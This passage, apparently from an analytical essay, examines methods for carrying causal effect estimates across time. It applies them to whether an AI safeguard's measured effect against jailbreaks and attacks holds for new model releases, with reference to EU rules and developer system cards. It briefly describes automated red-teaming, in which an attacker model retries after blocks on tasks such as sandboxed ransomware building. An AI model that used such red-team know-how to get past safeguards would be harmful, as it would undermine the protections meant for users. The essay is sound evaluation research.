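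Parikh and colleagues publish the formulas behind the simulation, so one can work out what each possible anchor would give with unlimited data:

| Anchor | Period 3 | Period 9 | Ratio | Transported effect (truth: 1.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm's mean | 3.30 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Treatment 2 arm's mean | 3.26 | 2.14 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Treatment 1 minus control | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
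| Treatment 1 minus treatment 2 | 1.22 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Treatment 2 minus control | −0.04 | 1.14 | about −32 | about −38 |

The two arm means reproduce the biases that Parikh and colleagues report for the common-arm design, −0.66 with the control as anchor and −0.24 with treatment 2. Coverage with the control anchor is 0%. Reusing the old effect of 1.18 without adjustment would have been closer to the truth than either estimate. Users of the common-arm design would get a warning in this case, because the ratios of 0.31 and 0.66 are much too far apart to be sampling noise.

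The replicated-trial design appears to survive even this. Parikh and colleagues explain that violations which affect both sides of a comparison alike cancel in the ratio. But the swings here do not affect treatments alike, and there is a simpler reason for the result. According to the trial lists in the appendix, the target trial compares treatment 1 with control, and so do both of the anchor trials. Writing $\tau_{ab}$ for that comparison's effect, with $S$ and $T$ for source and target, the estimate is

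$$\tau_{ab}^{S}\cdot\frac{\tau_{ab}^{T}}{\tau_{ab}^{S}}=\tau_{ab}^{T}.$$

This holds for any numbers, because the source effects cancel and leave the effect in period 9, which the anchor trial had already measured. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about time, so violating such an assumption can't affect it.

Parikh and colleagues say that the anchor pair differs from the target pair in every non-trivial use, because otherwise there is nothing to transport. Their simulations therefore test the design only where nobody would use it. Even there, reading the period 9 effect directly from the anchor trial would have been more accurate than the replicated-trial estimate. That estimate had an error of 0.143, while the oracle's error of 0.061 with 2,400 people implies that a single trial of that size measures an effect to within about 0.11.

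The last two rows of the table show what can happen with a different anchor pair. A careful analyst would reject treatment 2 minus control because its effect in period 3 is practically zero. Treatment 1 minus treatment 2 would not raise that concern, since its effect of 1.22 in period 3 is larger than the one to be transported. Yet using it as the anchor makes a benefit of 1.02 look like a slight harm.

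A proper check was possible because the simulated data include trials of treatment 2 against control on the right dates, even where all the assumptions hold. With 2,400 people, an estimate anchored on those trials would have been right on average, with a typical error of roughly 0.26. This is nearly twice the published figure because treatment 2's effect is only half as large as treatment 1's, and dividing by a smaller effect gives a less precise estimate.

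Some of the paper's other stress tests are more encouraging. When Parikh and colleagues shift one measured trait of the people in the target-date trials by up to a full standard deviation, the adjusted estimates keep close to 95% coverage, while the unadjusted ones do not. When they add a second time factor that the one-factor method ignores, common-arm estimates still have clearly smaller errors than the unadjusted source effect. The table above shows that this isn't always true, so whether scaling beats using the unadjusted effect depends on how the second influence enters.

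### The Upworthy headline experiments

Upworthy, an American media site, ran a randomised experiment for every article it published. Each visitor saw one of several packages of headline and image, and the site counted the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) released 32,487 of these experiments. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reported that a caching fault had probably stopped the site from assigning headlines at random between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The fault may affect 7,004 of the experiments (22%), and Parikh and colleagues leave those months out.

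The archive contains many experiments, but each one tests new headlines, so no treatment appears in more than one experiment. Parikh and colleagues therefore treat styles of headline as the treatments. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each headline into a list of 384 numbers, and headlines with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then sorts the headlines into 50 clusters of about 2,100 each, never putting two headlines from the same experiment in one cluster.

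Clusters are loosely defined treatments. A different headline represents cluster 17 in each experiment, so each treatment has thousands of hidden versions. The method requires the mix of versions to stay the same from month to month. Parikh and colleagues say the results hold with 30, 75 or 100 clusters and with another language model, but their table gives an exact error only for 50 clusters and lists the rest as "similar".

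Parikh and colleagues picked two experiments to transport. In Trial A, from February 2014, a headline from cluster 17 got a click rate 1.25 percentage points higher than one from cluster 10, which is a large effect given that cluster 10's average click rate was about 1.1%. In Trial B, from January 2014, cluster 46's click rate was 0.82 points lower than cluster 12's. They estimated each effect for the other months of 2014 and compared each estimate with a "ground truth" built from all experiments that compared the same two clusters that month. All figures in the table except the correlations are in percentage points.

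| | Trial A, replicated-trial | Trial A, common-arm | Trial B, replicated-trial | Trial B, common-arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard error | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Typical error | 0.27 | 1.05 | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with ground truth | +0.97 | −0.12 | −0.87 | +0.26 |
| Breakdown value | 0.024 | 0.142 | 0 | 0.083 |

In Trial A, the replicated-trial estimates rise and fall with the ground truth almost exactly, including in March, April and October, when the effect turns negative. In Trial B, they move in the opposite direction: the ground truth drops sharply from May to July, while the estimates stay near zero or go positive. The common-arm estimates stay close to the original result in both trials, which is enough to give them the smaller error in Trial B.

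The abstract's claim that the replicated-trial design "tracks the ground truth more faithfully" is stronger than one success and one reversal can support. It fits the March version better, which reported correlations of +0.71 and +0.52 for the same two experiments. That version also dated Trial B to December 2013, during the period with the caching fault. Because reworking the data can move a correlation from +0.52 to −0.87, neither figure deserves much weight.

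### Why the success in Trial A proves little

The Upworthy analysis has the same problem as the simulations. The replicated-trial design uses other experiments on the target trial's pair of clusters as its anchor. The ground truth also pools experiments on that pair, and Parikh and colleagues rescale it to match the trial's own result in the source month. Both series are therefore the source effect multiplied by the pair's effect in the target month and divided by the pair's effect in the source month. One would expect a correlation of +0.97 between two such series whether or not treatments share a time factor.

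The error figures for Trial A support the same conclusion. The replicated-trial estimates have an average standard error of 0.54 points but differ from the ground truth by only 0.27. Estimates this noisy should differ from an independent benchmark by at least their standard error, but they can come closer if the benchmark contains the same noise.

The reversal in Trial B is harder to explain. Parikh and colleagues suggest that this pair of clusters has different dynamics from the average in the ground truth, but the ground truth comes from the same pair, so it should have the same dynamics. Another possible explanation is the rescaling. To match Trial B's −0.82 points, Parikh and colleagues had to multiply the pooled effect by 12.4, so the pooled effect in January was only about −0.07 points. That is so close to zero that a small change in which experiments count, or in their weights, could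 reverse the sign of the anchor's January effect. Every later estimate would then have its sign reversed too, producing a strong negative correlation. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern. If it is right, the reversal comes from dividing by a number close to zero, and Trial B is weak evidence about separability. The factor of 12.4 also magnifies the ground truth's noise in every month (the factor for Trial A was 1.88).

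The common-arm results are more informative because that design did borrow from other treatments, using the ten clusters with the most data as anchor arms. In Trial A, its typical error was more than five times its standard error, so its intervals were far too narrow. This is partly because a ratio of two click rates is always positive, so a common-arm estimate can never change sign, while the ground truth did so in three months.

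The gap between treatment and measurement can't have caused the common-arm design's bias here, although the abstract gives it as the cause. As Parikh and colleagues note in an appendix, the analysis groups everything by calendar month, so the gap is the same for all experiments and any fading cancels out.

The changes of sign are hard to explain with a single shared time factor. Cluster 17 could beat cluster 10 in February and lose to it in March only if the factor turned negative, which would also reverse every other comparison on the site that month. It is much more likely that the relative performance of these two clusters changed for reasons specific to them, which would mean separability fails, or that the March experiments happened to use weaker headlines from cluster 17, which would mean the clusters are not stable treatments. Sampling noise in the ground truth may also account for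 some of the changes.

### Breakdown values and monthly drift

The breakdown values, the amounts of misfit that would overturn each conclusion, are small. For Trial A, they are about 2% of the control cluster's click rate with the replicated-trial design and 12.5% with the common-arm design. For Trial B, they are zero with the replicated-trial design, as for the coupon, and about 8% with the common-arm design.

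Parikh and colleagues compare these breakdown values with how much click rates normally move. The median change in a cluster's click rate from one month to the next was 0.22 points, about 15% of its average, which is larger than any of the breakdown values. They conclude that the Upworthy estimates are fragile. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because some of the monthly movement must be common to all clusters, and the method allows for a common proportional change. Only the movement specific to each cluster counts as misfit, and the paper does not separate the two. But for the replicated-trial estimate in Trial A, cluster-specific movement one ninth the size of the usual monthly change would be enough to reach the breakdown value.

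The archive could support a fairer test. Fifty clusters make 1,225 possible pairs, and many of them should recur. One could take a pair with good data in two months, hide the later result, and check whether the old effect predicts it better when adjusted by a temporal ratio from a different pair or when left unadjusted. Repeating this hundreds of times would show how often the borrowed ratio improves the estimate, which two hand-picked trials cannot show.

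## The case for relying on the earlier result

In one of Parikh and colleagues' simulations, the unadjusted old effect was closer to the truth than either common-arm estimate. A developer with a new model can likewise keep the old figure for its safeguard, and there is a good argument for doing so when the new model is very similar to the old one.

Take a filter that reads only the user's request. Its decision doesn't depend on the model behind it, so on a fixed list of attacks it blocks the same ones for the new model as for the old. The filter's effect is the share of attacks that it blocks and that would otherwise have succeeded. This share can change only if the two models respond differently to some of the blocked attacks. Let $B$ be 1 when the filter blocks an attack and 0 otherwise, and let $Y(0)$ be the outcome without the filter, as before. Then

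$$\big|\text{effect}_{\text{new}}-\text{effect}_{\text{old}}\big|=\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[B\,(Y_{\text{new}}(0)-Y_{\text{old}}(0))\big]\Big|\le P\big(Y_{\text{new}}(0)\ne Y_{\text{old}}(0)\big).$$

If the models give different results on 1% of attacks, an effect of 7 percentage points on the old model must be between 6 and 8 points on the new one. Two snapshots from the last days of training may well be that close. (The argument is weaker for a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and for attackers who adapt to each model.)

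A quick retest could easily be less accurate than the old result. Suppose the old result comes from 10,000 attempts with the filter and 10,000 without, and the retest has 200 of each. The standard error of the measured effect is about 2.4 points for the retest and 0.3 for the old result. The old result therefore has the smaller typical error unless the true effect has moved by more than about 2.4 points.

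### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who relies on an earlier result may be claiming that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one without the safeguard, that it has the same safeguard, or that the safeguard has the same effect. The first two claims can be true when the third is false. Suppose the safeguard is a filter that the developer hasn't changed, and both models fail in 10% of attempts without it. But the new model is better at resisting the attacks that the filter catches and worse at resisting those it misses. The filter might then reduce the failure rate by only 2 percentage points instead of 7, and users would face a rate of 8% instead of 3%.

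A smaller effect can also be harmless. If the new model fails in only 2% of attempts without the filter, users are safer than before even if the filter does nothing.

"Dangerous" is ambiguous. In policy documents, it mostly refers to capability, meaning how much a model could help someone do harm if it complied. A failure rate measures how often the model complies, and a less capable model can be easier to trick.

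### The EU's rules for similar models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

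*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, but the developer need not duplicate parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate". Such a rule is practical because full evaluations can take longer than the time between launches. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as a suitable period for most evaluations, while the median gap between Anthropic's launches is three weeks.

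That rule covers a model's own earlier assessments. A separate provision, for "similarly safe or safer" models, lets a developer rely on a different model, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. The developer must also know enough about its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

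The new model then qualifies, for one risk at a time, under these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in architecture, behaviour or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

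The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it can release the model without an independent external evaluation. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates to the report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

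*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains an Opus, a Sonnet and a Haiku together. The speaker says that if the developer shows Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. That reading is generous, because most of the exemptions concern outside evaluators and publication, and none covers the developer's own tests of whether its safeguards work. Samwald and colleagues require those tests, including tests under attack, and require them to be more thorough the more the release decision depends on the safeguards. They also require the developer to compare the risks with safeguards in place with the risks when testers draw out everything the model can do, which is close to comparing protected and unprotected arms.

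A developer could still argue that an old test of the safeguard is "still appropriate", a phrase that one of the Code's recitals uses without limiting it to the model's own assessments. But the developer would need an argument about the safeguard's effect, which the conditions for similar models don't supply.

### How Anthropic carries results over

Anthropic's system cards rely on earlier results in several ways. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested the cybersecurity safeguards on an earlier snapshot but considers the tests representative of the final model because "our safeguards generally operate equivalently across model snapshots". A helpful-only model acted as the attacker. It could call the protected model up to 400 times, learned when the safeguards had blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point and try again. Its tasks included building ransomware in a sealed-off environment, where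 a program checked whether it had succeeded.

That is plausible for two snapshots of one model, although Anthropic doesn't include a comparison of snapshots with the claim. It was more cautious in its biology tests, where it measured several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test. A developer could likewise test safeguards on a few snapshots and report the highest protected failure rate.

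Opus 5's biological safeguards involve a larger step, from one model to another. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, which Opus 5 had clearly outscored. That protection includes a bug bounty and classifiers that block dangerous requests. Neither the risk comparison nor the choice of protections measures how often the classifiers stop Opus 5 from helping with a weapon.

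Anthropic also left out some expensive studies. It ran only automated biology tests on Opus 5, without expert red-teaming or uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It argues that such studies are unlikely to change the risk assessment of a model that doesn't push the capability frontier, and that whether a model has crossed a danger threshold matters less once the necessary protections are in place. This is a sensible way to save effort, but these studies measure what the model can do, not how well the safeguards work.

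Studies with human participants resumed for more capable models. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists them again, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for the next version. Graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days in the equivalent exercise for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

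Anthropic has repeatedly carried safeguards over to newer models. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, although the newer model is more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet with cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5 enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5 and are "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.1. The table shows which claims such statements support.

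| Statement | No more dangerous | Same safeguard | Same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code | Yes | Partly | No |
| Sonnet 5 does not advance the capability frontier | Yes | No | No |
| Opus 5 has the same level of biological protection as Opus 4.8 | No | Yes | No |
| Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Opus 5's safeguards work equivalently across snapshots | No | Yes | Yes, between snapshots |
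| Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards are about as robust as Fable 5.1's | No | No | Partly |

The EU entry is "partly" because a developer can change a safeguard and still qualify, provided the change isn't likely to increase the risk. The Sonnet 5 entry depends on which model Sonnet 5 is compared with. Anthropic compares it with the more capable Opus and Mythos models. But Sonnet 5 is more capable than Sonnet 4.6, the model it replaced, so the finding is not a reason to reuse a result from Sonnet 4.6.

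Similar robustness is only partial evidence that a safeguard has the same effect on two models, because robustness describes only how each model performs with the safeguard. Suppose two models both fail in 3% of attempts with a filter. If the first would fail in 10% without it and the second in 4%, the filter lowers the failure rate by 7 percentage points on the first and 1 point on the second.

### Why similar benchmark scores are not enough

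The argument for keeping the old figure depends on the old and new models failing on nearly the same attacks. Benchmark scores are averages, so two models with equal scores can fail on different attacks. If each model fails in 10% of attempts, but never on the same attack, the filter could lower the new model's failure rate by anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points. A capability benchmark is even less useful here because it doesn't measure failures under attack.

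Lightweight benchmarks can also be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. On a virology test that includes images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under a strict reading, the higher score would prevent Opus 5 from counting as "similarly safe or safer" than Mythos 5, unless the gain is considered minor. Yet Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable in biology, partly because of a 24-hour protein design exercise. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in another.

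Two models can also have similar overall safety scores but differ in specific areas. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 5 on its standard safety evaluations, but in longer conversations Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A filter built to stop biological requests would have fewer failures to prevent on Opus 5.5 and would not help in the areas where the model got worse. Successive models can also differ much more than this. In the coding test, the injection rate without safeguards fell more than tenfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

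### When a wide margin makes the exact effect unimportant

A developer that only has to decide whether to release a model may not need to know the filter's exact effect on it. Suppose the developer will accept a protected failure rate of up to 5%, and the new model fails in 10% of attempts without the filter. The filter left 30% of failures on the old model but could leave up to 50% on the new one without changing the decision. In general, if the unprotected rate is $u$ and the limit is $L$, the filter can leave up to $L/u$ of the failures. If $u$ is below $L$, the release would be acceptable even without the filter.

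Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin of this kind when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for attackers getting around the safeguards and for how accurate similar past assessments were. A developer that applies earlier results to a later model therefore has a reason to record how well this worked in previous cases.

Anthropic has also widened its margin by making safeguards stricter. It made the classifiers for Fable 5.1 stricter because the model's cybersecurity abilities had increased, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It made a similar choice for Opus 5.5, as a temporary measure while it works to reduce false alarms. If a classifier is made stricter but is otherwise unchanged, it should stop at least as many of the old attacks as before. However, it is no longer quite the same safeguard, and extra strictness doesn't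 help against an attack that the classifier labels as an ordinary request.

A wide margin is useful to someone deciding on a release, but a customer who asks how well the filter works learns only that it is probably good enough. The margin also depends on how often the new model fails without the filter. If that rate were 20% instead of 10%, the filter could leave at most a quarter of failures and stay within the same 5% limit, so a filter that still left 30% would no longer be enough. The developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of this rate, which it can get by testing the new model only without the filter.

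## The case for testing one arm and scaling

A developer that tests only the unprotected version of a new release learns how much margin it has. Combining that test with the old result also gives an estimate of how often the protected version fails. The estimate comes from the common-arm design of Parikh and colleagues, with releases in place of months.

### From months to releases

| In the method | In the shop | In a safeguard test |
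|---|---|---|
| Unit | A customer | A test attack |
| Traits, $X$ | New or regular customer | Kind of attack |
| Treatments | Coupon or newsletter | Safeguard on or off |
| Outcome, $Y$ | The customer buys | The attack succeeds |
| Measurement time, $t_1$ | Month of the purchase | Release under attack |
| Treatment time, $t_0$ | Month of the email | Release for which the developer made or applied the safeguard |
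| Time part, $\Lambda$ | Season | The release's general susceptibility to attack |

Separability then means that moving from one release to the next multiplies every failure rate by the same number, whatever the kind of attack and whether the safeguard is on or off.

The method suits releases better than months in one respect, because a developer can run the same attacks on both releases, whereas the shop had to hope that its March customers resembled its January ones. This advantage is weaker with adaptive attackers, who write new attacks for each release, and it disappears with live traffic. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on a design platform that switched to a newer model halfway through. Server errors in the control group fell from 1.3% to 0.33%, but traffic and season may also have changed, so the drop doesn't measure the effect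 of the upgrade.

The treatment time is harder to translate. Developers repeat refusal training for each release, so $t_0$ moves with $t_1$. A filter built once keeps its old $t_0$ and gets older with every release. Its age may well matter if attackers learn to get around it or if the new model accepts inputs that the filter has never seen, but the common-arm design assumes it doesn't. Ageing would raise only the protected failure rate, because the unprotected arm has no filter. The arms would then no longer share a time factor, just as they don't when only the coupon's extra sales fade.

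The comparison with seasons is also strained more fundamentally, because a season is separate from both the coupon and the customer, while a release is the thing the safeguard protects. Replacing the release is arguably more like replacing the customers than like waiting two months. The method allows sudden jumps in susceptibility, so a large change between releases is not a problem in itself. However, anyone using the method needs to argue that the change affects both arms in the same proportion.

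### A constant risk ratio

Let $u$ and $p$ be the unprotected and protected failure rates on the old release, and $u'$ and $p'$ those on the new one. With a single factor,

$$u=\bar\theta_{\text{off}}\,\Lambda_S,\qquad p=\bar\theta_{\text{on}}\,\Lambda_S,\qquad u'=\bar\theta_{\text{off}}\,\Lambda_T,\qquad p'=\bar\theta_{\text{on}}\,\Lambda_T .$$

Dividing protected by unprotected cancels $\Lambda$ on each release, which leaves

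$$\frac{p'}{u'}=\frac{\bar\theta_{\text{on}}}{\bar\theta_{\text{off}}}=\frac{p}{u},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'=\frac{p}{u}\,u'.$$

The estimated new protected rate is the old risk ratio times the new unprotected rate. In the opening case, the filter cut failures from 10% to 3%, a risk ratio of 0.3. If the new release fails in 6% of attempts without the filter, the estimate with it is $0.3 \times 6\% = 1.8\%$. The longer calculation gives the same answer. The temporal ratio is $6/10 = 0.6$, the transported effect is $7 \times 0.6 = 4.2$ points, and $6 - 4.2 = 1.8$.

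Scaling therefore depends on one number staying the same across releases. For a filter that reads only the request, that number is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the filter misses, which scaling assumes is still three in ten on the new release.

Suppose attacks of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the test, succeed at a rate $u_k$ without the filter, and have a risk ratio $r_k$ with it. Then

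$$\frac{p}{u}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,u_k\,r_k}{\sum_k w_k\,u_k},$$

which is an average of the $r_k$, weighted by how many successful attacks there are of each kind. If each $r_k$ stays as it was, there are two simple ways for the average to stay constant. Either the new release changes the success rate of every kind of attack in the same proportion, or the filter works equally well against every kind, in which case the mix doesn't matter. Separability requires the first, but a developer could rely on the second. Without either, the estimate can be far off. Take again the filter that stops one kind of attack completely and misses another. If the 6% on the new release consists of 3% of each, the protected rate is 3% instead of 1.8%.

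*TransHarness* (2026), a paper on improving the software around AI agents, splits an intervention's effect into how often it acts and how much difference it makes when it does. Suppose the filter blocks 20% of attempts, and 35% of those would have succeeded, which gives the effect of 7 points. An unchanged filter still blocks 20% of the same list of attacks, so the effect is 4.2 points only if the share of blocked attacks that would have succeeded falls to 21%, in proportion to the overall failure rate.

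But the developer can count the share of successful attacks that the filter blocks, because the unprotected run on the new release shows which attacks succeed and the developer already knows which of them the filter blocks. Comparing the two lists gives the protected rate without scaling. Scaling is for cases where this doesn't work, such as when an outsider has only the published averages, when an attacker may change course after a block, or when the safeguard is refusal training, which has no separate list of blocked requests.

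When the assumption holds, scaling is also precise. Suppose the old test had 10,000 attempts per arm and the new one has 2,000, all without the filter. The scaled estimate of 1.8% then has a standard error of about 0.20 points. If the 2,000 attempts were instead made with the filter on, the standard error would be 0.30 points, because failures are then rarer and the count is noisier. A direct test would need about 4,500 attempts to match the precision of scaling.

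The calculation also works in reverse. If the developer tests only the protected version and finds a rate of 1.8%, dividing by 0.3 gives an unprotected rate of 6%. This could be useful for a product that never runs without its safeguard. But dividing by 0.3 more than triples any error in the measured rate, and if the filter has become less effective, the developer would wrongly attribute the extra failures to a more susceptible model.

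### Using a cheaper comparison as the anchor

The replicated-trial design takes the temporal ratio from a second comparison. For example, the developer could test both releases with and without a safety instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message). If the instruction lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8% on the old release and from 6% to 5% on the new one, its effect has halved from 2 points to 1, so the temporal ratio is 0.5. The filter's transported effect is then 3.5 points, and the protected failure rate is 6% minus 3.5 points, or 2.5%.

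That is higher than the common-arm estimate of 1.8%, and a faulty grader could explain the difference. Suppose the grader wrongly adds 2 points to the failure rate in every condition. The true unprotected rates are then 8% on the old release and 4% on the new one, so susceptibility has halved. With the filter, the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, which the grader reports as 3% and 2.5%. The replicated-trial design correctly predicts the 2.5% because the false alarms cancel out.

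Developers often use AI models as graders, and they update those too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that score essays. All five made the scoring harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one company's models. The risk ratio stays the same if a new grader counts 20% more failures in both arms, but it changes if the grader adds the same number of percentage points to both failure rates. It is safer to keep the old grader or to regrade the old transcripts with the new one.

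Scaling also requires the system prompt's effect to change with a new release in the same way as the filter's, and it might not. A model that follows instructions better may benefit more from a safety instruction, while a separate filter gains nothing. An instruction may even become harmful. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), an intervention that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash reach a certain stage of a security task made Gemini 3.7 Flash less likely to reach it. If the anchor behaved this way, the temporal ratio would be negative, and the developer would conclude that its filter causes failures.

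The ratio of the instruction's effects would also be very uncertain, because with 2,000 attempts per arm the effects would be 2.0 ± 0.9 points and 1.0 ± 0.7 points. The anchor comparison needs two arms on the new release, as many as a direct test of the filter. The design therefore saves effort only if the developer runs the anchor comparison anyway, or if testing the safeguard itself takes much more work, for example because it needs human attackers or a specially trained version of the model.

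Parikh and colleagues recommend computing both estimates where possible. They prefer the common-arm estimate if the anchor arms agree and the gap between treatment and measurement is fixed by design. The gap is fixed for refusal training that the developer repeats for every release. It is not fixed for a filter built once, so the filter's anchor should be a system prompt of the same age whose wording has not changed.

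### Do models differ in only a few ways?

The best general reason to expect scaling to work is that models seem to differ in only a few ways. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

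Ruan and colleagues then used these combinations to forecast how much certain techniques would help stronger models. One technique, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model write out its reasoning. Another, self-consistency, samples several such answers and combines them. On school mathematics problems, curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones fairly accurately, with and without the techniques. For a new model, they measure only its scores on other benchmarks and assume that the fitted curves still hold.

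This is close to what a developer wants for a safeguard, but it supports scaling less than it seems to. Ruan and colleagues did not scale the gain from a technique by the model's performance without it. They fitted a separate curve for each condition $a$,

$$E_a\approx\sigma\big(\beta_a^\top S+\alpha_a\big),$$

where $E_a$ is the error rate, $S$ is the model's short list of capability scores, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. When errors are rare, $\sigma(x)$ is close to $e^x$, so the ratio of two error rates is roughly

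$$\frac{E_{\text{on}}}{E_{\text{off}}}\approx\exp\big[(\beta_{\text{on}}-\beta_{\text{off}})^\top S+\alpha_{\text{on}}-\alpha_{\text{off}}\big].$$

The ratio stays constant as models improve only if the two conditions have the same $\beta$. In the techniques that Ruan and colleagues tested, $\beta$ differed. Chain-of-thought prompting gained more from scale than self-consistency, and its curve gave more weight to general knowledge and programming. An effect can therefore be predictable without being proportional to the unprotected rate. A developer with test results for a safeguard on a dozen earlier models could fit a separate curve for each condition instead of assuming a constant ratio.

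Later work supports the general picture, with exceptions. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to earlier models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at a given amount of training computation, then checked the curves on later models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but in mathematics the best attainable scores kept rising. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that a general ability factor rises strongly with model size, while abilities specific to one benchmark rise unevenly and sometimes hardly at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the difficulty of benchmarks as well as the capability of models, which could help when a developer has retired the test that produced an old figure.

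These studies all concern capability. For safety, the number of factors seems to depend on how much the tests cover. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five developers with 3,150 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing. The main pattern in the responses was 7.4 times as strong as the next, well above the paper's threshold of 3 for treating safety as a single factor. On a second set of prompts it was only 3.3 times as strong, which the paper calls borderline. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used eight benchmarks that also cover truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. Across 134 models, one factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused was almost unrelated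 to how truthful it was.

A single factor is therefore more believable for one family of attacks than for "safety" as a whole. A developer with several anchors can estimate the number of factors. Parikh and colleagues suggest tabulating the anchors' effects at several past times and counting the independent patterns that stand out from the noise.

Even if a single factor explains how models differ in safety, failure rates need not fall by the same multiplier on every prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues model the chance that a model with safety level $\theta$ responds safely to prompt $j$ as $\sigma(a_j(\theta-b_j))$, where $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. When failures are rare, raising $\theta$ by $d$ multiplies the failure rate on that prompt by about $e^{-a_j d}$. The multiplier is the same for all prompts only if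 all the $a_j$ are equal, and $a_j$ varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. If $a_j$ is four times as large for one prompt as for another, an improvement that leaves 61% of failures on the prompt with the smaller $a_j$ leaves only 14% on the other. The mix of successful attacks then changes, and the old risk ratio holds only if the filter catches both kinds of attack equally well.

These studies also compare models in a given condition, which is weak evidence about how a safeguard's effect differs between them. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it reports one minus the risk ratio for the same guardrail on several models. On every model, the guardrail nearly eliminated some weaknesses and barely changed others. Its effect on a third group depended on the model, and in some cases it made the weakness worse. The models were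 not successive releases of one product, which might be more alike, but the results do not support a constant ratio across models in general.

### Proposals to forecast results for new versions

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes a proposal with the same motive. Uplift trials can take months, so the paper suggests using a regression to predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores. For a minor new version, the developer would run only the benchmarks, with human trials reserved for spot checks and cases where the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This assumes that a given gain on a benchmark always brings the same gain in uplift. There is little data to fit the regression to so far, since the paper's review of published studies lists only nine uplift ratios, from several different tasks.

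Other researchers use the same causal ideas mainly to urge caution. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose using transportability, the theory of when causal findings carry over to new settings, to decide when findings about a model's inner workings apply elsewhere. *Beyond Update Counts* (2026), on methods for updating a model while it is in use, calls it an unsupported shortcut to assume that a ranking of methods will hold in a new setting. Its rankings differed between two models, and it advises testing the same methods directly in the new setting. For trials of how AI affects people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating each result with its scope and adding that generalising beyond that scope "requires additional evidence".

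### Two precedents from medicine

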